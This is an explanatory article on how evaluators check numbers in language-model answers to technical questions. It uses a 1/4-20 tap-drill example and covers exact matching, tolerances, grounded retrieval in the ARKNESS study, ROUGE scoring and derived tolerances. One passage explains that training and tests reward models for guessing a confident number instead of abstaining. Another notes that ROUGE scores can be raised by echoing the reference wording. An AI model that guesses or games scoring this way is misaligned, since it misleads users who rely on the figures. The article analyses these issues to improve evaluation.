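# Measuring numerical hallucination in language-model answers to technical questions: reference values, tolerances and grounded comparisons

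## What it means to check a number in a technical answer

Engineers, machinists and students ask language models technical questions, and the answers contain specific numbers, such as a diameter, a cutting speed or a range of temperatures. Some of these numbers are wrong. A numerical hallucination is a number, range or unit presented as fact in a model's answer that is either wrong according to a reference or unsupported by the source the model received. Researchers disagree about whether both failures should be called hallucinations. To measure how often they occur, an evaluator has to decide whether the number in each answer counts as correct, and evaluators do this in different ways.

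A machinist might ask which drill to use for a 1/4-20 tap. A tap is a tool that cuts a screw thread inside a hole, and 1/4-20 means that the thread is a quarter of an inch across, with 20 threads to the inch. *Creating Threaded Holes*, a workshop guide from the University of Pennsylvania, describes making a small divot to guide the drill, then drilling a pilot hole, then using the tap. The pilot hole has to be narrower than the finished thread because the tap cuts the thread from the metal left by the drill.

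*Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025), a study of machining questions, gives as an example a model's answer that recommends an 8 mm drill for "a perfect fit". An 8 mm hole is 0.315 inch wide, which is wider than the quarter-inch thread, so the tap would cut no threads and a quarter-inch bolt would fall through.

A table in the National Bureau of Standards' *Screw-Thread Standards for Federal Services* (1969) gives the right answer. For a 1/4-20 thread in classes 1B and 2B, which cover general work, the finished hole must measure between 0.196 and 0.207 inch. The customary drill is the No. 7, with a diameter of 0.2010 inch. The table also lists five others, from the No. 9 at 0.1960 inch to the No. 5 at 0.2055 inch, which should produce holes within or near those limits. An answer of "8 mm" is therefore plainly wrong, but an answer other than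 "No. 7" can be right.

### The parts of a technical number

A number in a technical answer has a value, a unit, a precision and conditions under which it holds, and any of these can be wrong.

The unit is the easiest part of a number to get wrong, and unit errors are often the most serious. If the correct diameter is 0.2010 inch (5.105 mm), an answer of "0.2010 mm" has every digit right but is too small by a factor of 25.4.

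Precision is how finely a number is stated. The University of Florida's *Tap & Drill Chart* gives the No. 7 drill as 0.201 inch, while the federal table gives 0.2010. Read strictly, 0.201 covers anything from 0.2005 to 0.2015. An evaluator who compares text character by character will count the two figures as different answers, even though they match when rounded to three decimals.

People most often leave out the conditions. The limits of 0.196 and 0.207 inch hold for classes 1B and 2B, and they come from a particular edition of the handbook, which replaced one from 1957. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for checking figures before a reader sees them, includes the conditions in the record for each trusted figure, which lists an indicator, an entity, a time, a value, a unit and notes such as the dataset version. For example, one record lists economic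 growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7 percent, which nobody could check without the year.

### Four kinds of number in one table

Technical numbers also differ in where they come from, and the tap-drill question happens to involve four sorts.

Some values are true by definition. A No. 7 drill has a diameter of 0.2010 inch because toolmakers agreed on that size. No experiment could show otherwise, and you can't calculate the diameter from the number 7, so you have to look it up or remember it. A defined value has no uncertainty of its own, though a committee can change it in the next edition of the standard.

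Others follow by calculation from stated inputs. The tap maker OSG (2024) prints the formula for a tap drill:

drill diameter = thread diameter − (0.01299 × percentage of full thread ÷ threads per inch)

The percentage of full thread is the height of the thread the tap cuts, as a share of the full height in the standard. For a quarter-inch thread with 20 threads per inch and 75% of full thread, the formula subtracts 0.0487 inch from the 0.2500-inch diameter and gives a hole diameter of 0.2013 inch. The constant in the formula, 0.01299, comes from the geometry of the thread. The thread profile is a 60-degree triangle whose height is 0.866 times the spacing between threads. A full thread in the standard is three quarters of that height, and the hole has thread on both sides, so a full thread reduces the diameter by 2 × 0.75 × 0.866 = 1.299 times the spacing, or 0.01299 times the spacing for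 each percent.

Anyone who uses the same inputs gets 0.2013, and changing the percentage of full thread to 65% gives 0.2078. The formula can also be solved for the percentage of thread, and a diameter of 8 mm gives about minus 100.

Both figures are correct, because the formula gives a diameter of 0.2013 and the nearest drill in the standard set, the No. 7, has a diameter of 0.2010.

A third kind of number comes from measurement. Drills cut holes slightly wider than themselves, and the National Bureau of Standards table includes the average excess from tests in which drill manufacturers bored 2,808 holes in cast iron and steel with six sizes of drill. For the No. 7 drill the mean excess is 0.0038 inch, so the probable hole is 0.2048 inch across and the thread drops from 75% to 70% of full height. Any single hole will differ from that mean. The mean also depends on the test conditions, which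 were ordinary shop equipment and holes about one and a half times as deep as the drill is wide, each measured halfway down. The No. 6 drill, at 0.2040 inch, is comfortably inside the limits, but the excess makes its probable hole 0.2078 inch, just outside them.

Finally, recommendations depend on circumstances. OSG suggests 60% to 70% of full thread for deep holes in materials that cut freely, such as aluminum and mild steel, but 75% to 85% in thin sheet. For deep holes in tougher metals such as stainless steel, it suggests 55% to 65%. The federal handbook bases the recommended hole size on the length of thread that the bolt will grip. For a 1/4-20 thread, its rule gives 0.196 to about 0.2015 inch for a very short grip, and about 0.204 to 0.210 inch for a grip of one and a half to three times the bolt's diameter.

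A recommendation from a reputable source can also conflict with a standard. For steel, stainless steel and iron, the University of Florida chart recommends half of full thread and a 7/32-inch (0.219-inch) drill, which is well over the 0.207 inch that classes 1B and 2B allow. A student who follows the chart will probably get a usable hole that is easier to tap, but an inspector with a class 2B gauge will reject it. Whether "7/32 inch" is a correct answer therefore depends on whether the student or the inspector is asking, which can't be determined from the question alone.

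### Scoring an answer

A reference value is the number that an evaluator treats as correct when scoring an answer. The answer key is the full set of reference values for a test, with their units and any alternatives the evaluator will accept.

Relative error is the usual measure of how far an answer is from its reference value. It is the absolute difference between the two, divided by the size of the reference. If the reference is 0.2010 inch, an answer of 8 mm has a relative error of 57%. The tolerance is the largest error at which an answer still counts as correct. Machinists also use "tolerance" to mean the permitted variation in a part, but here it refers only to scoring.

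Relative error is unreliable when the reference value is zero or close to it, because dividing by the reference exaggerates small differences. An evaluator can instead set a fixed tolerance and a proportional one, and apply whichever is larger. Solatorio writes this as max(δ, ρ|v\*|), where v\* is the reference value, δ is the fixed tolerance and ρ is a fraction of the reference. Under this rule the text must also contain a word such as "about", so that an approximate figure cannot pass as an exact one. Solatorio also allows matching after rounding, where the result can depend on the number of decimal places. If a model's answer gives Philippine growth as 6% and the official figure is 5.7%, the answer passes when the evaluator rounds to whole numbers and fails at one decimal place.

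When more than one value is right, an evaluator can use an acceptable range, which contains all the values that would work or be correct. The table below shows two ways of scoring five possible answers to the drill question. For simplicity, the scoring treats the hole as having the same diameter as the drill, although drills cut slightly larger holes.

| Answer | Diameter (inch) | Relative error against 0.2010 | Within a 5% tolerance | Within 0.196–0.207 inch |
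|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 7 | 0.2010 | 0% | yes | yes |
| 13/64 inch | 0.2031 | 1.1% | yes | yes |
| 5.3 mm | 0.2087 | 3.8% | yes | no |
| 7/32 inch | 0.2188 | 8.8% | no | no |
| 8 mm | 0.3150 | 56.7% | no | no |

Both methods reject 8 mm, and only one accepts 5.3 mm. An evaluator who accepted only the exact reference value would also reject 13/64 inch, even though the federal table lists that drill.

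### Where the model's number comes from

A baseline answer is one that a model gives from its training alone. For a grounded answer, the model also receives documents, database records or the results of a tool such as a calculator. Retrieval is the automatic search that selects the passages or records to supply. In the drill example, retrieval would ideally find the row for 1/4-20 in a thread table and supply it to the model with the question.

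Solatorio points out that a model can cite the correct dataset and still print the wrong figure, and describes a case in which a model received a deliberately altered drug dosage and "corrected" it to a different value. It helps to distinguish whether a number is true from whether it has source support, meaning that it appears in the supplied material or follows from it. A model that copied the altered dosage would have had full source support for a wrong number.

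Studies also distinguish between open and closed models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run the model on their own computers. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families include well-known examples. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, is available only through its owner's service.

A language model can give a drill size it has not learned because of how it is trained. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In that writing, a question about drill size nearly always leads to a diameter and a unit, so the model learns the form of the answer thoroughly, whether or not it has learned the particular figure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a student guessing on a hard exam, and argue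 that both training and the usual tests reward the guess.

Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with one chance in ten of being right then earns a tenth of a mark on average, while abstention (declining to give a number) earns nothing. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the paper's co-authors, proposes taking marks away for errors. If a wrong answer loses one mark, the same guess loses 0.8 of a mark on average, so abstention scores better. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. It gives a good reason for a model to print some diameter when it has no reliable one, but it does not explain why that diameter would be 8 mm.

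### Four views of a correct number

Evaluators have four main ways of deciding that a number is correct. The most direct is to match it to the number in a trusted document, which suits defined values such as the diameter of a No. 7 drill. They can also calculate the value and accept any answer within a tolerance of it, which works best for numbers that follow from stated inputs, like the 0.2013 inch from the tap-drill formula. A third way is to accept any number within an acceptable range, which is better suited to recommendations because they shift with the material and the job. Finally, evaluators can check only whether the source that the model received supports the number. This works best for measured values that belong to one report or one set of tests, such as the 0.0038 inch by which a No. 7 drill cuts oversize.

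## Matching the number in a trusted document

The simplest way to check a number is to look it up. The evaluator picks an authoritative document and marks the answer correct if its value and unit match the document's, so nobody has to decide how large an error to accept.

Matching works best for defined values such as drill sizes. Autodesk's *Fundamentals of CNC Machining* (2014), a beginners' guide to computer-controlled machine tools, includes a chart of drill diameters. The diameter falls by 0.0005 inch per size from 80 to 88 and by 0.0004 inch per size after that, but sizes 56 and 57 differ by 0.0035 inch. No simple formula gives this series, so the evaluator must use the table.

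Exact matching also catches mistakes that a looser rule would miss. A No. 82 drill measures 0.0125 inch and a No. 83 measures 0.0120 inch, 4% less, so an evaluator using a 5% tolerance would accept either size in place of the other.

The other argument for this view is traceability. When a reference value comes from a specific row of a table, anyone who disputes the score can check the table. A user can do the same if the answer cites its source. An expert's judgment that a value is "about right" may be just as accurate, but other people can't check how the expert reached it.

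### How ARKNESS retrieves a number

Hoang and colleagues, who supplied the example of the 8 mm drill, work at the University of Connecticut and a US Army vehicle research center. In a June 2025 preprint, they described ARKNESS (Augmented Retrieval Knowledge Network Enhanced Search & Synthesis), a system built around traceability. They wanted it to show where each number came from and to run on a factory's own computers, without sending part designs to an outside company.

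They started with nine documents: Autodesk's guide and eight research papers and reviews on subjects such as five-axis milling, industrial robots and the energy use of machine tools. GPT-4o read the documents a paragraph at a time and broke each paragraph into facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "5-axis CNC milling machine tool", "has", "five axes of motion". Each fact is stored with the sentence it came from so that a reader can trace it. Facts that share a subject or object are linked to form a knowledge graph. This one holds 4,329 facts, and 1,902 of them (44%) come from Autodesk's guide.

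When a question comes in, a small model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The same model has already converted every fact. ARKNESS then measures how closely the question's vector q and each fact's vector e point in the same direction:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) ÷ (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The result is 1 when the two directions are identical. The system picks the facts with the highest scores and can also follow links from those facts to their neighbors, keeping the best few at each step. It places the selected facts and their source sentences in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer. For the preprint's main results, Hoang and colleagues supplied the ten highest-scoring facts and followed no links.

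In a later revision of the manuscript, Hoang and colleagues let the number of facts vary with the question. Each fact's score is now the similarity for the fact together with its source sentence, plus half the similarity for the sentence alone. The system keeps facts that score at least half a standard deviation above the candidates' average, with a suggested minimum of 5 facts and maximum of 50, and then follows links for up to ten steps. On quantitative questions, this worked better than keeping a fixed ten facts for every model they tried.

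Similarity of meaning is a poor way to tell apart facts that differ mainly in their numbers. The facts for drill sizes 82 and 83 are almost the same sentence, so the language model still has to pick the right one from those it receives.

The test questions were either multiple choice or open-ended. Some were "machining specific" and asked for numbers, while the rest were "content specific" and asked about statements in the documents that involve no calculation or quantity. Hoang and colleagues tested three open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with sizes in billions of parameters) and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). Newer models have replaced all seven, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models know.

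### The drill-size answers

The preprint includes each model's full answers to three questions about drill diameters. Here, a wrong answer is one that doesn't match the reference value in Autodesk's chart. The table gives the baseline answers to two of the questions, in inches unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Type | No. 82 (reference 0.0125) | No. 84 (reference 0.0115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 0.820 | 84 mm |
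| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.082 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | open | 0.82 | 1.0119 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.0120 | none given |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0.4130 | 0.0860 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 0.0156 | 0.0095 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | closed | 0.0400 | 0.040 |

No model gave a correct diameter for any of the three drills. The third, No. 89, measures 0.0091 inch. For No. 82, the answers ranged from 0.0120 to 0.82 inch, and the largest is about 66 times the true size.

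Hoang and colleagues point out that the open models tended to treat the drill's label as its measurement. Llama 3.1 8B's answer cited a nonexistent size-conversion formula to support 0.082 inch. Qwen's answer described No. 82 as 82 thousandths of an inch but then gave the figure as 0.82, ten times as much.

The closed models made a different kind of error. Across the three questions they gave ten wrong diameters, all of which Autodesk's chart lists for other drills. GPT-4o answered 0.0120 inch, the diameter of No. 83. GPT-4o mini answered 0.4130, the diameter of the letter Z drill, and 0.0860, that of No. 44. For No. 89, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 0.2010 inch, which is the diameter of No. 7. A program that only checked whether the number appears somewhere in the trusted document would pass all ten, so an evaluator has to compare the number with the entry for the right drill.

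GPT-4o gave no diameter for a No. 84 or No. 89 drill, and answered that the standard numbered sizes stop at No. 80, with a diameter of 0.0135 inch. Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered that the range ends at No. 80 when asked about No. 82, but it still gave a diameter. That diameter was larger than the one for No. 80, even though the model had correctly stated that drills get larger as their numbers go down.

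With facts from the graph, all seven models gave the right diameter for all three drills, so all 21 answers were correct. Three questions are a very small sample, and the authors chose which ones to print, but the contrast is still hard to attribute to luck. It fits the case for supplying documents well, because these values are arbitrary and the models had not reliably learned them, yet even a model with 3 billion parameters could copy them from a supplied fact. The printed answers on cutting speeds also changed to match the guide's single figures, although Autodesk describes even the best cutting data as "just a starting point".

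### Scoring numbers by shared words

For the full set of open-ended questions, Hoang and colleagues mostly used ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. All three give every word equal weight, even though one word contains nearly all the information in an answer about a drill.

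The reference answer for No. 82 is "The decimal equivalent of Drill Size 82 is 0.0125 inches", which is ten words if the diameter counts as one. A common way to compute ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L is

score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose a model writes the same sentence with 0.0120 instead of 0.0125. Nine words match, so it scores 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90. Another model answers only "0.0125", which matches one word and scores 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18, about a fifth of the wrong answer's score.

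Length has a similar effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash's baseline answer for No. 82 is 54 words long because it explains how drill numbering works before giving a diameter. If its last figure had been correct, seven words would have matched in order, for a ROUGE-L score of 14 ÷ 64 = 0.22. The model could then raise its score more than fourfold, without changing the number, by dropping the explanation and repeating the question's wording.

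This makes the headline gain hard to interpret. Supplying facts multiplied ROUGE-L on quantitative questions by up to 8.1 in the preprint and up to 8.9 in the revision. Some of that gain surely comes from correct numbers, but some probably comes from the form of the answers, since the printed examples of grounded answers are short and follow the reference sentence almost word for word.

Hoang and colleagues also measured semantic similarity, which compares the vectors of the two texts. It rose by a factor of at most 1.2 on the quantitative questions. They take this to mean that the models already had a strong basic understanding of the quantitative content. But the drill answers suggest that the score can be high even when the number is wrong, which leaves it little room to improve. A sentence that gives the wrong diameter for the right drill is about the same subject as the correct sentence,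 so their vectors are likely to be close.

Neither version of the manuscript reports how many open-ended answers contained the right number. The multiple-choice results are therefore the better evidence, because each of those answers is either right or wrong.

### Two versions of the results

In the preprint's abstract, Hoang and colleagues claim that ARKNESS reduced "numeric hallucinations by 22 pp" (percentage points). The body of the preprint doesn't define a measure of numeric hallucination or report a count of such hallucinations. The closest figures are Llama 3.2 3B's gains on quantitative multiple-choice questions of 21.6 points in accuracy and 22.4 points in F1, a score that penalizes both wrong and missed selections, but neither figure is a hallucination rate. The revised abstract omits the claim, and the revision also omits the drill-size answers.

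The question set also changed. The preprint's abstract mentions 155 questions, but the four groups listed in the body total 259, including 45 quantitative multiple-choice questions. In the revision, the groups total 294, including 72 in that category. The authors count 280 unique questions because some appear in both formats.

Baseline scores changed a lot between the two versions. On quantitative multiple choice, GPT-4o went from 0.667 to 0.833 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.267 to 0.805. The new questions are the most likely cause, though a change in how questions were posed or scored could also have contributed. Better retrieval can't explain the difference, because baseline answers don't use retrieval. With four options, blind guessing gets about a quarter right, so Gemini 2.0 Flash did barely better than chance on the first set of questions.

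Even the difference between open and closed models depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint, the two groups had almost the same mean baseline accuracy, about 0.46. In the revision, their accuracies on quantitative multiple-choice questions differ widely, as the table below shows.

| Model | Type | Baseline | Grounded | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 0.833 | 0.944 | 11.1 |
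| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0.805 | 0.889 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 0.805 | 0.889 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | closed | 0.778 | 0.944 | 16.6 |
| Mean of closed models | | 0.805 | 0.917 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | open | 0.714 | 0.775 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.658 | 0.711 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | open | 0.711 | 0.842 | 13.1 |
| Mean of open models | | 0.694 | 0.776 | 8.2 |

The closed models lead by about 11 points at baseline and 14 points when grounded. Every model improved when given the facts, but the closed models improved more on average. In the preprint's test of graphs of different sizes, however, a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved by 20.3% with the full graph, compared with 12.1% for GPT-4o.

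The gap is less certain because the open models' scores do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 72, as all the closed models' scores do (GPT-4o went from 60 right to 68). The open models' scores may be averages over repeated runs, or those models may have answered a slightly different set of questions.

The revised abstract also states that ARKNESS lets smaller models "match or surpass the accuracy of much larger cloud models". On quantitative questions, this holds only for Qwen, and only when Qwen has the documents and the larger model doesn't. Grounded Qwen scored 0.842 and ungrounded GPT-4o 0.833, a difference of less than one question in 72. Grounded GPT-4o scored 0.944, 10 points higher than grounded Qwen. The two grounded Llama models scored below every closed model's baseline.

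The preprint makes a stronger claim, that the 3-billion-parameter Llama with ARKNESS "matches" GPT-4o's accuracy. But on quantitative multiple-choice questions, it reports a score of about 0.583 for Llama with ARKNESS, below the 0.667 for GPT-4o with no documents. On the non-quantitative questions, both models scored 0.933 without ARKNESS.

The uneven comparison is defensible because a factory that refuses to send its documents to an outside company has to choose between a local model with the documents and a cloud model without them. All three open models ran on a single consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory. Qwen's result is useful to that factory, but it doesn't show that supplying documents removes the advantage of a larger model, and the table suggests the opposite.

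Hoang and colleagues also convert accuracy into money. They take a gain of 16.6 points and infer 166 fewer wrong recommendations for every 1,000 planning decisions. At $450 for each avoided error, they estimate a saving of $74,700. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate uses the best of the seven results in the table and assumes that decisions in a workshop resemble multiple-choice questions about a beginners' guide. It also assumes that nobody would have noticed the wrong recommendations before acting on them.

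### Questions written from the same documents

According to the body of each version, GPT-4o generated the test questions from the same nine documents it had turned into the knowledge graph. Both abstracts describe these questions as "industry-curated". GPT-4o was also one of the seven models tested.

The reference values and the supplied facts therefore come from the same pages. A model that copies the relevant supplied fact will score as correct even if the page is wrong.

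Misprints in Autodesk's chart show how this could go wrong. The chart lists drill size 96 twice, at 0.0063 and 0.0075 inch, and has no size 93. It also gives the 13/64-inch drill as 4.159 mm, when multiplying 13/64 by 25.4 gives 5.159 mm. If GPT-4o had written a question about that entry, a grounded model that copied 4.159 would have passed, while a baseline model that did the multiplication would have failed. There is no sign that the test included such a question, and the three diameters in the printed answers fit the regular steps of the chart.

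HSMWorks' *Fundamentals of CNC Machining* (2016), another edition of the guide, has the same errors, so checking against it would not help. Its publisher describes the material as checked and accurate, but places the entire risk as to its accuracy "with the reader". Traceability lets a user find the page a number came from, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that page.

GPT-4o could also introduce errors when it wrote the questions. One sample in the preprint asks for the recommended feed, in inches per revolution, for drilling 303 stainless steel, and offers 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0020 and 0.0030. Autodesk's guide lists these as feeds for milling that steel, each for a different range of tool diameters. The guide's drilling feeds don't vary with the material, but range from 0.002 inch for the narrowest drills to 0.015 inch for the widest. The question has no single answer without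 a diameter, and three of its four options aren't among the guide's drilling feeds.

A sample question in the revision has a different weakness. It asks for the diameter of a No. 91 drill and the recommended cutting speed for drilling aluminum, and the correct option pairs 0.0083 inch with 300 surface feet per minute. No other option includes 300, so a model that knows the cutting speed can pick the right answer without knowing the drill's size. Weaknesses like this may partly explain why GPT-4o got 60 of 72 multiple-choice questions right at baseline but gave none of the three drill diameters without options to choose from.

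Building the graph adds another step at which a number can change. The revision includes two checks on the extracted facts that the preprint lacked. First, Hoang and colleagues compared 400 randomly chosen facts with their source text, which directly supported 338 of them, a precision of 0.845. Second, they marked up 100 passages by hand and found 161 facts, of which GPT-4o had extracted 115, a recall of 0.714. Both figures measure faithfulness to the documents, so a misprint copied exactly would count as correct.

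They also ran every fact through a smaller language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It marked 3,158 facts as supported by their source, 69 as contradicting it, and the remaining 1,102 as uncertain. The authors then reviewed the last two groups by hand and corrected errors. They write that the final graph contains only facts that passed one check or the other. That is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.845, unless the 400 facts came from the graph before the corrections. If they came from the finished graph, roughly 670 of its 4,329 facts lack direct support in their sources.

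A fact in the revision's own diagram of the graph illustrates such an error. It recommends a feed of "500 inches per revolution" for cutting polycarbonate with carbide tools, which would move the tool nearly 42 feet for each turn. Autodesk gives 500 for polycarbonate and carbide as a cutting speed in surface feet per minute. The guide's milling feeds for that plastic are between 0.001 and 0.009 inch per revolution. An evaluator who compared only the digits with the trusted document would find a match.

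## Agreeing with a calculated value within a tolerance

No handbook lists the hole diameter for every combination of thread size, pitch and percentage of full thread, but anyone can work it out with the tap-drill formula. When the answer depends on the numbers in the question, the evaluator can compute the reference value from those numbers and accept any answer that is close enough:

|answer − reference| ≤ tolerance × |reference|

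A tolerance is needed because people who make no mistakes still get slightly different figures. If a machinist working in millimeters rounds the 0.2013 inch from the earlier example to 5.11 mm, the answer converts back to 0.2012 inch, and an exact match would reject it.

Calculated references have other advantages over copied ones. A program can produce new questions by changing the inputs, so a model can't do well just by memorizing the test. Anyone who disputes a score can repeat the calculation.

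The question has to state everything the calculation needs, including its conventions. Düzkar (2026), in *THERMOQA*, uses software to compute reference values for 293 thermodynamics questions. Many involve enthalpy, a measure of the energy in a fluid with an arbitrary zero point. Two common ways of modeling air give enthalpies about 126 kJ/kg apart. No reasonable tolerance could cover that gap, since the textbook value at room temperature is only about 300 kJ/kg. Düzkar follows the textbook convention for air and states the zero point in every question about the refrigerant R-134a.

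### Tolerances set by custom

Many evaluators have counted an answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. SciBench, a 2023 set of college-level science problems, uses this tolerance, and so do several tests that ask models to read values from charts. It makes sense for charts, since a reader can only estimate the height of a bar, but it is harder to justify for calculations, where two people with the same inputs usually agree to within a fraction of a percent.

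Düzkar accepts an answer within 2% of the reference or within 0.5 of it, whichever is more lenient. Solatorio's rule has the same form. Düzkar gives two reasons for the 2%. It is the usual tolerance for engineering homework, and it is well above the uncertainty of the steam formulas, which is under 0.1%, so a failed answer reflects an error by the model rather than an error in the reference. The second reason only sets a minimum, and would justify 0.5% or 10% equally well.

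The rule's fixed margin of 0.5 was too wide for small values. It is wider than 2% whenever the reference is below 25, and some thermodynamic quantities are always between 0 and 1. If a power plant's efficiency is 0.40, the rule accepts anything up to 0.90. Düzkar found that values with errors above 20% had passed, and cut the margin to 0.02 for efficiencies and other quantities without units. That is 5% of an efficiency of 0.40, but only 0.5% of the value for a refrigerator that moves four units of heat per unit of work.

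Quantities with units can have the same problem. A kilogram of liquid water at room temperature takes up about 0.001 cubic meters, so an answer of 0.4 cubic meters would pass under the printed rule, although it is 400 times too large. The printed rule doesn't treat volumes separately, though the scoring code may. The size of a fixed margin also depends on the unit, because 0.5 kJ is a thousand times 0.5 J.

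### Partial credit

Under a single cutoff, an answer that just misses scores the same as one that is wildly wrong. Some evaluators therefore divide the relative error into bands and give partial credit. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) does this for 420 problems about the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. It uses relative error because the quantities span many orders of magnitude, which makes any fixed margin meaningless. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses narrower bands for numerical answers in a test of 3,392 questions on wireless networks.

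| Relative error | Credit in Zheng and colleagues | Credit in Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over 50% | 0 | 0 |

Averages of partial credit are hard to interpret. With the heat-shield bands, a model that is 40% off on every problem averages 0.3, and so does a model that is exactly right on three problems in ten and earns no credit on the rest. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by also reporting how many answers fall in each band. Their headline score comes from a model judge's assessment of the reasoning, not from the bands.

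The two tests also treat units differently. The heat-shield test gives numerical credit to an answer with the right digits and the wrong unit, and counts the unit error separately. Tong and colleagues give such an answer zero. Their example is "30 dBm" in place of "30 dB". The first is a power of one watt and the second is a ratio of 1,000, so the answer is wrong even though the digits match. Zero is the better score for anyone who plans to use the number, but a separate count of unit errors helps show what went wrong.

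Tong and colleagues also give zero when the answer and the reference have different powers of ten, to separate harmless rounding from errors that could cause a network outage. But a tenfold error is already far outside the 10% limit, so this check adds nothing to the score. Applied literally, it could even give zero to a nearly exact answer, because 9.99 and 10.01 have different powers of ten but differ by only 0.2%. The check is more useful for labelling errors. When Tong and colleagues classified the errors made by GPT-4o, now an old model, 23% were confusions of unit or magnitude.

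GPT-4o scored 51.82% with a strict limit of 0.1% and 68.00% with the bands, so about a third of the marks it lost under the strict limit were for answers that were nearly right. The paper's own system, which could use a calculator and other tools, gained much less, going from 79.05% to 84.64%.

The choice of tolerance can change which system scores higher. ADAS, a method for designing AI agents automatically, scored 52.07% under the strict limit, slightly above GPT-4o, but 62.32% with the bands, well below GPT-4o. The ranks printed beside these scores put GPT-4o ahead both times, which doesn't match the strict scores. Tong and colleagues describe their thresholds as engineering heuristics and plan to test others.

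### Conditioning

A fixed percentage also doesn't account for calculations that magnify small errors. Conditioning describes how much a calculation magnifies or shrinks a small relative error in an input. If a 1% change in an input changes the answer by 4%, a small relative error in that input grows by a factor of 4.

The tap-drill formula scales a relative error by a different factor in each direction. Raising the percentage of full thread by 1%, from 75 to 75.75, reduces the hole diameter by about 0.24%, from 0.2013 to 0.2008 inch. The formula can also be used backward, to find the percentage of thread that a given drill leaves. In that direction, increasing the drill diameter by 1%, from 0.2010 to 0.2030 inch, lowers the percentage of thread by 4.1%, from 75.4 to 72.4.

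The error grows because the thread depends on the difference between the outside diameter, 0.2500 inch, and the drill's diameter. That difference is only 0.0490 inch, so an extra 0.0020 inch is a much larger part of it than of the drill's diameter. Subtracting two similar numbers often increases the relative error in this way.

Düzkar notes that a 2% error in the enthalpy at a turbine's inlet can become a 10% error in the efficiency of the whole cycle. A model that recalls a slightly wrong enthalpy could therefore pass the first step under the 2% rule and fail the last one, even if all its later arithmetic is right. This may be what an engineer wants, because the final efficiency is wrong. But the evaluator should know that a 2% tolerance is much stricter at the end of the calculation than at the start.

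Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, adjust for conditioning directly. Their study is mainly about whether models reject mechanics problems that have no solution, but they also had to grade numerical answers to the valid ones. For each answer y, they change each input x by 0.1% in both directions, estimate the factor, and keep the largest:

κ = max |∂ ln y / ∂ ln x|

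The tolerance is then

max(1%, 0.1% × κ)

An answer with a factor of 10 or less gets a tolerance of 1%, and one with a factor of 30 gets 3%. Yang and Wang discard any problem with a factor above 50, so the tolerance never exceeds 5%. For quantities that can be close to zero, they add a fixed minimum.

Yang and Wang also choose problems to suit the tolerance. Each problem in this set has at least one tempting textbook shortcut that gives a wrong answer, and they keep the problem only if every main shortcut gets at least one requested number wrong by more than 10%. Most wrong methods should therefore give answers well outside the tolerance. If the wording allows a second reading, that reading must change the answer by less than a third of the tolerance. Two independent methods must also agree on every reference value to one part in a million.

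This seems to make the results less sensitive to the exact cutoff. When Yang and Wang multiplied all their tolerances by up to five, the ranking of the models didn't change. The wireless test shows that results aren't always this stable.

### Deriving a tolerance from the questions

In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) goes further and derives the tolerances from the test questions. The test, published in October, covers medical physicists' calculations for radiation treatment, medical imaging, nuclear medicine and radiation protection. An error in one of these calculations can affect every patient treated on a machine. The documents that govern the work don't set a tolerance for grading a hand calculation, so Nusrat had to find one.

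Ten programs generate the questions, one for each type of calculation. Each program picks realistic inputs, rounds them to the precision that the question will show, and computes the reference value from the rounded numbers. The model therefore receives the same inputs that the program used. The questions have three levels of difficulty, from a basic exercise to the complete hand calculation for a clinical task. A grading program converts units and checks the number, with no human or model judge.

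To set the tolerance, Nusrat generated 300 questions for each type and level. A program multiplied every decimal input by a random factor between 0.9995 and 1.0005, a change of at most 0.05%, which is also the most that rounding to four significant figures can change a number. It then recalculated the answer. The program repeated this process 20 times for each question and recorded the largest change in the answer. Nusrat then took the 99th percentile of these largest changes, the amount that 99% of the questions stay within.

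Nusrat then added the largest error that rounding the final answer could introduce, which is 0.5% for an answer with three significant figures and 0.05% for one with four. Finally, Nusrat chose the smallest tolerance that covered the sum from a list of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The table shows the results for four of the ten types.

| Calculation | Effect of input changes | Final rounding | Sum | Tolerance used |
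|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating a treatment beam | 0.252% | 0.05% | 0.302% | 0.5% |
| Setting the length of a treatment | 0.310% | 0.50% | 0.810% | 1% |
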